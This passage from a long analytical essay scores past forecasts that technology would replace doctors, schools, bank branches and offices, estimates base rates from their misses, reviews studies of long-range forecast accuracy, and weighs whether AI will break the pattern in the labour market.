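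The study compared workers within the same company, so a bad year at one employer cannot explain the gap. Critics point out that technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and that interest rates rose in 2022, which may have hurt junior programmers more than other staff. Even if AI caused the entire fall, the fall is about a quarter of the one Amodei described, and it covers only the most exposed jobs.

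The newest assessment comes from Amodei's company, Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, its head of economics, had found no material rise in American unemployment from AI. In March, McCrory and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff had written that unemployment had not risen systematically since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI, but that companies might be hiring fewer young people into the most exposed jobs. Hiring fewer beginners involves no layoffs, so the change could go on for some time before it showed in the unemployment rate.

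## What base rates the record gives

Nine of the forecasts described so far can be counted as hits or misses. In each, the forecaster expected technology to take over at least half of what an in-person institution or its staff did, and the due date has passed. The table gives each outcome on the four-level scale. The lowest level, addition, includes cases in which hardly anyone used the technology.

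| Forecaster and year | Claim | Due | Situation at that date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gernsback, 1925 | Doctors treat patients through remote-controlled hands instead of visiting them | 1975 | Hardly any patients had seen a doctor on a screen | Addition |
| Gernsback, 1955 | Doctors do almost everything remotely except serious operations | 1975 | The same | Addition |
| AT&T, 1971 | All Americans work from home | 1990 | About 3 per cent of workers usually did | Addition |
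| Deloitte & Touche, 1995 | Half of American bank branches close | 2005 | More branches than in 1995 | Addition |
| Christensen, Horn and Johnson, 2008 | Half of high school courses are online | 2019 | Less than 6 per cent | Addition |
| Maxmen, 1976 | Doctors are obsolete | About 2023 | More than twice as many doctors as in 1976 | Addition |
| Tata Consultancy Services, 2020 | Only a quarter of its staff need to be in the office at once | 2025 | Staff had to come in five days a week | Addition |
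| Christensen, 2011 | Half of American colleges go bankrupt | 2026 | About 15 per cent had closed by 2022–23, and at most 40 per cent of study was online | Partial substitution |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI replaces most radiologists | 2026 | About 10 per cent more radiologists | Addition |

None of the nine ended in elimination or majority substitution. One ended in partial substitution and eight in addition, so all nine were misses.

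Some entries depend on a judgement. Deloitte's entry counts branches, not transactions. The claims attributed to AT&T and Maxmen come from later writers, and Maxmen's date could also be 2026 or 2033. The later dates that Christensen and Hinton gave are not separate entries, because that would count the same outcome several times.

The count leaves out forecasts that are not yet due. Drucker's prediction that big campuses would become relics runs until March 2027, Seldon's forecast about teaching until September 2027, and Christensen and Horn's forecast about the weakest quarter of colleges until November 2028. The scoring rule also excludes forecasts of a technology's use and of what "could" happen. Because all nine forecasts counted were misses, there is no way to tell whether forecasters with something to sell did worse than the others.

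### The rate after nine misses

The raw success rate is 0 out of 9, but it would be rash to conclude that such a forecast can never come true. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, gives a more cautious estimate. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule starts from the assumption that every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* misses in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so each miss makes the high rates less plausible. The estimate is the average of all the possible rates, weighted by how well each explains the misses:

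∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2)

Adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the nine recorded misses puts the chance of a hit at 1/11, or 9 per cent. With no evidence, this rule gives every forecast a 50 per cent chance, which is generous to a claim that all doctors will become obsolete. A common alternative adds half a hit and half a miss, which gives 0.5/10, or 5 per cent.

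Neither figure says how high the true rate could be. If it were 10 per cent, nine misses in a row would happen 39 per cent of the time, so the list cannot rule that out. At 20 per cent they would happen 13 per cent of the time. The usual cut-off is the rate at which they would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^9 = 0.05 gives the upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) = 28 per cent

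Nine misses are therefore consistent with any success rate from zero to more than one in four. If Drucker's campus forecast were already counted as a miss, the estimate would be 8 per cent and the upper bound 26 per cent.

### Nine forecasts about five institutions

Both formulas assume that the nine outcomes are independent, but Gernsback's two forecasts concerned the same technology and had the same due date, so one outcome settled both. Ten more forecasts like Hinton's would lower the estimate to 5 per cent without adding any evidence.

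Of the nine forecasts, four are about medicine, two are about offices, and one each is about high schools, colleges and banks. If each of these five institutions counts once, the record is 0 out of 5, the estimate is 14 per cent and the upper bound is 45 per cent. That is probably too strict, because Gernsback and Hinton both wrote about medicine but discussed different technologies nearly a century apart. The list amounts to between five and nine independent tests.

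After the due date, offices and bank branches joined colleges as cases of partial substitution by December 2026, although technology explains only part of the fall in the number of branches. Clinics were on the border between addition and partial substitution, and high schools had lost very little. An undated forecast that technology would take a lasting minority share would have been right about at least three of the five.

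### Adding the services that shrank

Technology took most of the business of cinemas and travel agencies, and eliminated video shops. The record contains no forecast about them precise enough to score, so they can count only as cases. Adding them to the five institutions gives eight services, three of which lost more than half their business. The rule of succession then gives 4/10, or 40 per cent.

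That figure estimates how often a service eventually lost most of its business, whereas the 9 per cent is based on nine forecasts that this would happen by a stated date. If somebody had predicted, when the first confident forecasts appeared, that each of the three services would halve within ten years, only the cinema forecast would have been a hit. With twenty years allowed, all three would have been hits, though only just for travel agents.

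The table shows how much the base rate depends on the reference class. For classes with at least one success, the upper bound is the highest true success rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing no more successes than were observed.

| Reference class | Successes | Rule of succession | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine forecasts | 0 of 9 | 9 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Without the two known only second-hand | 0 of 7 | 11 per cent | 35 per cent |
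| With four undated forecasts added | 0 of 13 | 7 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Forecasts about medicine only | 0 of 4 | 17 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Five institutions | 0 of 5 | 14 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Nine forecasts and three shrunken services, ten years allowed | 1 of 12 | 14 per cent | 34 per cent |
| The same, twenty years allowed | 3 of 12 | 29 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Five institutions and three shrunken services | 3 of 8 | 40 per cent | 71 per cent |
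| Cinemas, travel agencies, video shops and bank branches | 3 of 4 | 67 per cent | 99 per cent |

The four undated forecasts are the 1973 prediction about bank tellers, Papert's about schools, Drucker's about commuting and Lütke's about offices. Including them makes the rate look too low, because they could still come true.

The bottom row is the least trustworthy. Once one knows which businesses shrank, it is easy to justify that class by saying that its businesses sold standard products or transactions. A forecaster should choose the class before looking at the outcomes. With so few cases, almost any sensible-sounding class can be made to give the answer one wants.

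### How the lists were made

Selection bias arises when successes and failures have different chances of getting into a sample. Its effect is easiest to calculate in odds, meaning successes divided by failures:

observed odds = true odds × (chance of finding a success ÷ chance of finding a failure)

Suppose technology had taken most of the business of 8 out of 40 services, a true rate of 20 per cent. A researcher looking for services that shrank might find 6 of those 8 but only 8 of the 32 that survived, and would then calculate a rate of 6 out of 14, or 43 per cent. The three shrunken services in the record have the same problem, because they were included for having shrunk. Nobody has compiled a complete list, which would also include record shops, photo processors, libraries, gyms, hairdressers and many others.

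The list of forecasts is probably biased the other way, because correct predictions are more easily forgotten. If a correct displacement forecast is only a fifth as likely to be remembered as a wrong one, the upper bound that nine misses place on the true rate of correct forecasts rises from 28 to 66 per cent. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### How long-range forecasts do in general

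One remedy for selection bias is to score every item on a list made in advance. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, did this with the 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the century in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Eight judges rated each forecast on a scale from "Bingo" (1) to "What?" (5), and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. The judges gave a good rating to the forecast of satellite broadcasts to homes and a poor one to the forecast about human hibernation.

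About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The rate was about 80 per cent for computers and communications, and no higher than 50 per cent in any other field.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) notes that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. The odds they gave for a second list of "less likely" innovations work out at between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have put the first list above 83 per cent. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he acknowledges that the wording is ambiguous.

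Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored when an event happened as well as whether it did. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when.

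Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule for Open Philanthropy to 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They contained 769 forecasts looking at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. Mullins could check 435 of them, and 152 (35 per cent) succeeded. Of the six subjects, population had the highest success rate, at 41 per cent, and the economy had the lowest, at 19 per cent. Forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead did about as well as those looking exactly ten years ahead, whereas Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply with distance.

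The 30 per cent rule can produce odd results. Under it, the 2008 forecast about high school courses could come true at any time from late 2015 to early 2022. The forecast would therefore count as correct because of the school closures of 2020, even though pupils later went back. With one hit in nine instead of none, the rule of succession gives 18 per cent instead of 9.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report the highest accuracy. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score their accuracy from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technologies averaged 0.87, and forecasts about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

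Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as fully correct if any developed country had a tested system, a commercial product or an experimental unit in use. This standard was much easier to meet than one based on adoption. They chose it because armies often buy a new weapon only when they need it. They also treated statements that something was "possible" as predictions that it would happen, and they did not count the important technologies that the forecasters had missed.

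| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Judges' average rating of "good" or better | About 45 per cent |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Event within 30 per cent of the forecast's length | 38 to 39 per cent up to ten years, 14 per cent beyond |
| Mullins | 435, at least ten years ahead | The same | 35 per cent |
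| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Working system available somewhere | 76 per cent (average mark) |

Displacement forecasts look worse than any of these groups. If their true success rate were Mullins's 35 per cent, the chance of all nine missing would be only 2 per cent. But if the nine amount to five independent tests, the chance of all five missing would be 12 per cent, which is not especially surprising. At the 14 per cent success rate that Fye and colleagues found for long-term forecasts, the chance of nine misses would be 26 per cent. The comparison is also uneven, because a forecast that half of an institution will disappear is bolder than most of the forecasts in these studies.

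### The argument over the futurists

Karnofsky's favourable verdict on futurists rests on a study he commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research, reported in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022). The researchers searched about a third of the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions, which reduces selection bias. He looked at predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

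| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the last group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44 per cent |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47 per cent |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32 per cent |

Together the three were right 171 times out of 389, or 44 per cent. Luu argues that near misses should count as wrong. Counting all the ambiguous predictions as wrong lowers the figure to 37 per cent, and Luu would put it lower still, because he thinks several of the "correct" predictions were too vague to score.

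Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record something between mediocre and fine, relying on volunteers' ratings in which about half of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true. The predictions for 2019 did much worse, with 52 per cent rated flatly false. Luu checked a public list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited as 86 per cent accurate, and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 per cent. Luu also averaged the volunteers' ratings for each 2019 prediction, and only 3 of 105 came closest to "true".

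The strict reading is better for estimating how often a specific claim comes true. Karnofsky is asking whether thoughtful guesses about the distant future are worth anything, and a near miss has some value for that question. He has also argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to hope that the answer was yes. The nine displacement forecasts would all fail on either reading, because none was a near miss.

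### Why Muehlhauser doubts these exercises

Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy found vague wording and unstated confidence, among other problems. He also thinks a success rate means little without a baseline, such as the guesses of ordinary educated people at the time, because anyone can score well by making easy forecasts. Luu gives the example of the economist Bryan Caplan, who won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who had predicted something extreme. Someone who had bet against all nine displacement forecasts would also have a perfect record.

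Mullins tried to supply a baseline by calculating that a random date would succeed 21 per cent of the time. Her results do not support her conclusion that every forecasting method beats an uninformed guess, because she tested only whether a method did significantly worse than guessing. Panels of experts succeeded 17 per cent of the time, below the baseline, though the difference could be due to chance. Muehlhauser found the baseline unconvincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

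His other doubts concern the forecasters' motives and the design of the studies. Even the people who made the best-known long-range forecasts seem never to have gone back to check them, so they had little reason to be careful. Researchers have rarely assigned forecasters to methods at random, so it is hard to tell whether a method caused the better results or its users chose easier subjects. Accuracy on one kind of question also may not carry over to another.

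*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. Similarly, knowledge of radiology or teaching may help with some questions about the future of hospitals and schools but not others.

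### Feasible is not the same as adopted

Muehlhauser also gives a broader impression of past futurists in *Futurism's Track Record*, based on his reading rather than on measurement. He thinks they judged what would become technically feasible much better than the educated opinion of their day did. But they were often too optimistic about dates, and they showed little ability to foresee a technology's social consequences or which inventions would sell.

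The numerical studies do not clearly support him on dates, since both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. But timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened. In Mullins's main sample, 236 of the 423 forecast events had happened, and the other 187 were left out of the comparison. Many of those forecasts were presumably too optimistic, so omitting them partly explains the apparent balance between early and late.

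The nine displacement forecasts fit his distinction between feasibility and social effects. About five would pass if judged only on whether the technology worked by the due date, though all five failed as forecasts of displacement. Banks could handle most transactions outside branches by 2005, schools and colleges could teach whole courses online, Tata's staff could work from home, and software could match radiologists on some kinds of scan. Five out of nine is 56 per cent, well within the range of the general studies.

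In 1964 Clarke forecast that in perhaps fifty years a person would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb's scorers marked the forecast correct, and Karnofsky agreed, taking it to mean business calls. Clarke had said only that this would be possible, and in 2014 fewer than one in twenty American workers worked mostly at home.

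## Why the forecasts failed, and whether AI removes the causes

About five of the nine failed forecasts were right about what the technology could do, so overestimating the technology can't be most of the explanation. Writers on the subject have proposed six causes. None fits every case, and AI weakens some much more than others.

### The rest of the bundle

The most common explanation is that forecasters saw how cheaply a machine could deliver the content of a service and ignored everything else the service provided. The writer Nicholas Carr, in *MOOCs and the distance-learning mirage* (Rough Type), quotes an 1878 prediction in the New York Times that the phonograph would teach reading and spelling without a teacher's attention, so that "a school may almost be conducted by machinery". Schools would still have needed someone to supervise the children. Carr thinks forecasters keep making this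 mistake because the benefits of being in a room with other people are hard to describe.

The forecasts failed partly because some services require physical contact. The best evidence for this comes from American medicine. Medicare's payment rules were the same for every specialty, yet psychiatrists moved far more of their visits online than surgeons did, because surgeons have to touch the patient.

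Cinemas and offices fit the bundling explanation less well. Cinemas sold an evening out as well as a film, but still lost about four-fifths of their ticket sales. Offices supply company, training and supervision, but Americans still moved about a quarter of working days out of them. The parts of a bundle that technology doesn't replace protect an institution only if customers value them enough to keep paying for the whole.

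Jobs, too, are bundles of tasks. In *Messy Jobs* (2026; summarised in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, 2026), the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that AI can automate a task without automating the job that contains it. Radiologists find abnormalities, check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, explain them to other doctors and sign the report. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same point about truck drivers in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Drivers also secure the load, inspect the truck twice a day and deal with customers and paperwork, and those duties are harder to automate than motorway driving.

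AI can provide far more of an institution's bundle of services than any earlier technology could. It can mark an essay, answer a follow-up question and, in Utah, prescribe an acne cream. It can't give an injection or look after a six-year-old while the parents work. This cause of failure has largely gone for adults who want only an explanation or advice, but it is almost as strong for primary schools as it was in 1878.

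### Learners left alone

Few correspondence and MOOC students finished, partly because nobody notices when a student at home stops working. But most of Hawaii's radio students earned their credit, and the Open University has lasted half a century. Students in both wanted a qualification, and the Open University gave its students tutors. The lack of supervision doesn't explain why forecasts about doctors, banks or offices failed.

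An AI tutor can answer at midnight and send the reminders that Udacity once paid staff to send, but the pupils who most need help may not use it. Justin Reich, the MIT researcher who studied the edX courses, says in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All* (2026) that designers have often built help buttons into lessons, and that strong pupils press them while struggling pupils do not. Pupils in the Tennessee trial seldom opened their AI tutor.

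Access to computers is no longer the obstacle in American schools. The Argument, an online magazine, reports that 88 per cent of public schools give every child a laptop or tablet, and that typical use of Khan Academy raised mathematics scores by 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 51st. A better AI tutor could start the conversation itself, but a teenager can ignore software more easily than a teacher standing beside the desk. Nor can it help pupils who do not turn up, and Reich told MIT News (*On technology in schools, think evolution, not revolution*) that chronic absence is the biggest problem in the schools serving the poorest children.

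### Licences, accreditation and payment

The law reserves some work for licensed people, and insurers and governments pay mainly for approved providers. Suppose an insured patient pays $20 towards a doctor's visit that costs $150, and a remote service outside the insurance charges $40. The patient saves $20 by going to the clinic, even though the remote service is much cheaper to provide.

Some rules favored in-person institutions, including Medicare's rules before 2020 and the 50 percent rule on student aid. Online colleges grew quickly once Congress exempted them from the 50 percent rule. But rules explain less than people trying to replace these institutions tend to suggest. Medicare kept paying for remote visits after 2020, yet their share of all visits fell by seven-eighths, and no licensing law kept clerks in offices before the pandemic.

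More of these rules apply to AI than applied to video, because a doctor on a video call still holds a licence and can be sued. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, lists malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices as overlapping checks on careless use. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) warns that bans on practising law without a licence may keep AI legal advice from people who can't afford a lawyer.

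Some of this caution is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Legislators can change a rule in one session, though, as Utah and Illinois did in opposite directions. Payment rules also matter much less when the alternative costs almost nothing. In the example above, a free chatbot is cheaper than the $20 visit even if the insurer pays nothing toward it.

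### Everyone at once

Home working stayed rare for decades partly because people lost more by working from home when their colleagues did not. People could book a flight online or buy a television without others doing the same, and cinemas, travel agencies and video shops are the services that shrank most.

Schools are the counterexample, because lack of coordination did not keep children in classrooms. *A Failure to Disrupt* (Reich, 2020) reports that schools closed for more than 1.6 billion learners in spring 2020. Everybody switched to remote learning at once, the result was a disaster for most families, and the children went back.

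People can start using a chatbot individually, so this cause seems not to apply to AI. Organisations take longer to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's finding that electricity barely raised factory productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

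How fast AI is spreading is disputed. According to the Chicago Booth article, people have adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that 40 per cent of American adults used it in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Both claims can be right, because many people can adopt a technology quickly while using it for only a small share of their working time. The figures for working hours are more than two years old.

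### Incumbents adopt the tool, and demand grows

Institutions usually adopt the technology that was supposed to replace them, as Christensen's own followers accept. The Christensen Institute's *AI in classrooms* repeats his complaint that schools "crammed" computers into classrooms to keep teaching the way they already did, and Horn (2026), in *Despite Rapid AI Adoption, ‘Rip Van Winkle’ Would Still Recognize the Classroom*, extends the point to AI. Colleges did the same with online courses and kept their students.

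Cheaper service can then bring in more customers. Suppose a tool lets each worker do *a* times as much, and competition passes the whole saving on, so that the price falls to 1/*a* of what it was. If the elasticity of demand is *ε* (the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by a small 1 per cent), customers buy *a*^*ε* times as much, and the number of workers needed changes by a factor of:

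*a*^*ε* ÷ *a* = *a*^(*ε* − 1)

If the tool doubles output per worker and *ε* is 1.5, the service needs 41 per cent more workers. If *ε* is 0.5, it needs 29 per cent fewer. By Hinton's account, hospital scans belong in the first group and customer service in the second.

Lawyers may be in the first group for a less encouraging reason. Curl and colleagues write that when American litigants began exchanging documents electronically, each side used the large volume of files to burden the other, and costs did not fall. Chang (2026) suggests that cheaper compliance will tempt governments to write more regulation, which would recreate some of the work AI had removed.

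Growth in demand protects workers only while part of the job still needs them. If AI handled a whole service, extra customers would require more computing but no more staff. This cause therefore weakens as the machine's share of the job approaches 100%, and call centres have already moved some way towards full automation.

### Forecasters with something to sell

Some forecasters had something to sell, which gave them reasons to exaggerate and to forget the last forecast. Edison meant to rent out films, Suppes co-founded a company that sold computer lessons, and Deloitte & Touche advised banks. Second Breakfast's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too* notes that Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, predicted a revolution in personalised learning before predicting one in AI.

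A financial motive can't make a forecast fail, and forecasters without one were wrong too. Maxmen didn't sell computers, and Drucker didn't own an online college. Goldwyn, who was right about television, predicted trouble for his own industry.

Many of today's forecasters sell AI, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism, though how much is hard to judge. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, calls mass unemployment an odd thing for AI companies to advertise, and thinks they sincerely expect it. But the forecast may appeal to investors even if it frightens the public, because investors would like to own whatever replaces a large wage bill.

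Sceptics also have books to sell, and they too misquote forecasts. In the 2026 interview, Reich said Thrun had expected fifty universities to be left in ten years. Thrun had predicted ten institutions in fifty years, so Reich's version turned a forecast for 2062 into one that had already failed. Reich had quoted it correctly in 2020.

### Comparing the causes

| Service | Did the technology supply what most customers came for? | Could one customer switch alone? | Did rules or public money favour the old provider? | Outcome |
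|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video shops | Yes | Yes | No | Elimination |
| Cinemas | Mostly | Yes | No | Majority substitution |
| Travel agencies | Mostly | Yes | No | Majority substitution |
| Bank branches | For routine transactions | Yes | Little | Partial substitution |
| Offices | For some jobs | Rarely | No | Partial substitution |
| Colleges | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partial substitution |
| Clinics | Mainly where the visit is talk | Yes | Yes | On the border of addition |
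| High schools | No | Rarely | Yes | Addition |

The services that shrank most have the same answers in all three columns, so the table can't show which answer mattered most. Its entries are also judgements made with the outcomes already known. The return to school after 2020 and the comparison between medical specialties separate the causes better, and both suggest that the bundle was the strongest cause. Offices are the main case where coordination mattered more.

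### Baumol's cost disease

Many forecasters also had an economic argument. In 1965 the economists William Baumol and William Bowen tried to explain why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet now as they did in Beethoven's day, yet they earn far more (Chicago Booth Review, *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease*). Otherwise they would leave for better-paid work. When wages rise in industries that become more productive, other employers have to match them, so services whose productivity stays flat become more expensive.

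Suppose a furniture maker and a music teacher each earn $20 an hour. The maker produces one chair an hour and the teacher gives one lesson, so a chair and a lesson each cost $20. Over the next 35 years furniture makers become twice as productive, a growth rate of about 2 per cent a year, and all wages double to $40. A chair still costs $20, because an hour's work now produces two, but a lesson costs $40 because it still takes an hour.

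Suppose a household works 40 hours a week and earns $800, which buys 30 chairs and 10 lessons. Lessons take 25 per cent of its budget. If its wages double and it still buys three chairs for every lesson, its $1,600 buys 48 chairs and 16 lessons. It has more of both, but lessons now take $640, or 40 per cent of its budget.

The household can still afford lessons after their price doubles, because the growth that made them more expensive also raised its income. An hour's wage buys one lesson before and after. Baumol made this point in a 2012 book, according to the Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold*. Someone who looks only at prices sees lessons getting more expensive while recordings of them get cheaper every year, and may conclude that the teacher can't last. Drucker reasoned this way about university costs in 1997. In 1983 Baumol forecast that services associated with the quality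 of life would become relatively more expensive while mass-produced goods got cheaper (VoxEU's *How William Baumol created cultural economics*). That forecast has held up much better than the forecasts of replacement.

Economists mostly accept the theory but disagree about how much it explains. When the University of Chicago polled a panel of economists in 2017, 59 per cent agreed that rising productivity in manufacturing pushes up the cost of services such as education and health care. The figure was 88 per cent when answers were weighted by confidence. Caroline Hoxby thought economists greatly overstate the theory's importance for education, and David Cutler pointed out that health care has a good deal of technical progress.

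Cost disease does lead to replacement where a cheap substitute is good enough. Barbers and plumbers raise their prices and stay in business, but many schools found live music too expensive and hired disc jockeys, according to a post on ArtsJournal. AI could produce more substitutes like the disc jockey, but it could also make teachers more productive. If it took over half of each music lesson, the price would drop from $40 back to $20. The teacher's remaining half-hour would then rise in price again, reaching $40 the next time wages doubled.

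### The case that AI is different

Earlier technologies, from the post to the video call, carried a person's words further. Television could not answer a pupil, so schools still paid for a teacher beside each set. A video visit takes as much of a doctor's time as one in the clinic. AI produces the words itself. It can detect a mistake, try another explanation, and then book, file or prescribe for someone, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls several-fold each year. If AI can do all this at falling cost, it removes the staffing expense that kept earlier technologies from replacing in-person institutions.

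This argument leaves only two of the nine scored forecasts as precedents, Maxmen's and Hinton's, which were about machines that would exercise a professional's judgement. Both missed, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 78 per cent. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, that a technology may arrive gradually and still be unlike the ones before it.

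The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can. If it will, almost by definition no jobs are left for people. The post also proposes paying people to record themselves doing a task and training the next model on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In November 2025 they signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. Both sides agreed that "strong AGI", meaning systems that do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and cheaper, would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it within ten years. The three *AI 2027* writers expected strong AGI between 2030 and 2035.

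### The case that it is not

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is powerful and compare it with electricity. They argue that a new capability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Better models, in their view, speed up only the first of these stages. They expect the whole process to take decades, with people moving into specifying what AI should do and checking that it did it. Examination scores are a poor guide to when this will happen, because the easiest skills to test are seldom the ones that make a professional useful. They concede that translators and copywriters have already lost substantial work.

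Reich reaches a similar view from studying classrooms. He says teachers first use a new tool to do what they were already doing, and well-off pupils gain most. When people say AI is unlike anything before it, he replies that children already carry computers connected to most of the world's information and experts, and that the effect on learning ranges from small to bad. He interviewed 120 American teachers and pupils for his latest project and found no sign that AI had transformed the school day, though many teachers have moved essay writing into class to stop pupils handing in a chatbot's work.

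Reich's interviews are good evidence of how schools use AI now, but weak evidence about AI tutors that do not exist yet. Phones gave pupils information but left the teaching to others, a limit AI is supposed to remove. Horn, an interested party, complained in Education Next that Reich's 2020 book overstated its case.

### When people want a person

AI's capability matters much less if customers insist on a human being. Reich reports teachers whose pupils want the teacher's comments on their writing rather than a machine's. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered business students a free stress assessment. Of those told that a doctor would make the diagnosis, 40 per cent signed up, compared with 26 per cent of those told that a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate. In a 2023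 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment.

The preference is weaker when people judge the words without knowing who wrote them. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) asked health professionals to compare doctors' and a chatbot's answers to 195 medical questions from an internet forum. The professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in nearly four comparisons out of five. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies written by other people, until the readers learned that AI wrote them. People seem to value, in part, that a person took the trouble to reply.

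How much people will pay to deal with a person is uncertain. The students in the stress experiment gave up nothing by choosing the doctor. Outside experiments, hundreds of millions of people ask a chatbot about their health every week, and by 2021 only about one in seven American households with a bank account relied mainly on a teller. Klarna kept human agents for customers who asked for them and let AI handle most conversations. The preference for a person probably protects premium services better than it protects most of the market, except where customers are paying for the relationship, as in a classroom of young children.

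### What each side replies

People who expect a break can accept nearly everything that Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed. Electricity did change factories, though it took forty years, and travel agents lost half their jobs in about two decades. Slow adoption affects when change comes, and in the joint statement Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. Capability has also advanced faster than the statement assumed. It said that AI would not work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, described mounting evidence that agents could work for very long periods on certain kinds of task.

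Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that strong AGI assumes the conclusion. To become reliable at nursing or teaching, a system has to learn from real patients and pupils, and hospitals and schools will limit how fast it may practise on them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he restricts his framework to a world without a discontinuity such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He and Kapoor have said that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if such self-improvement happens.

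They can also point to the record of machines that did take over the work itself. Bessen, who studied the bank tellers, later found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, the elevator operator. Many others shrank a great deal, so his finding is much weaker evidence against majority substitution than against elimination.

The economic figures have so far supported Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In May 2026, when economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of jobs, though he disagrees with them about AI's dangers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay separate from the similarly titled one on LessWrong, grants that they are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035.

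### Observations that would separate them

Much of the news about AI can't settle the argument. Both camps expect AI to match experts on most existing tests within a few years, and neither would be surprised by the loss of call-centre jobs or by AI in every school. The useful observations concern services that combine many functions and have strong rules. The entries below follow from the two arguments, though neither camp has endorsed them.

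| What to watch | If AI follows earlier technologies | If AI breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Numbers hold steady or grow as AI reads more scans | Numbers fall while scans increase |
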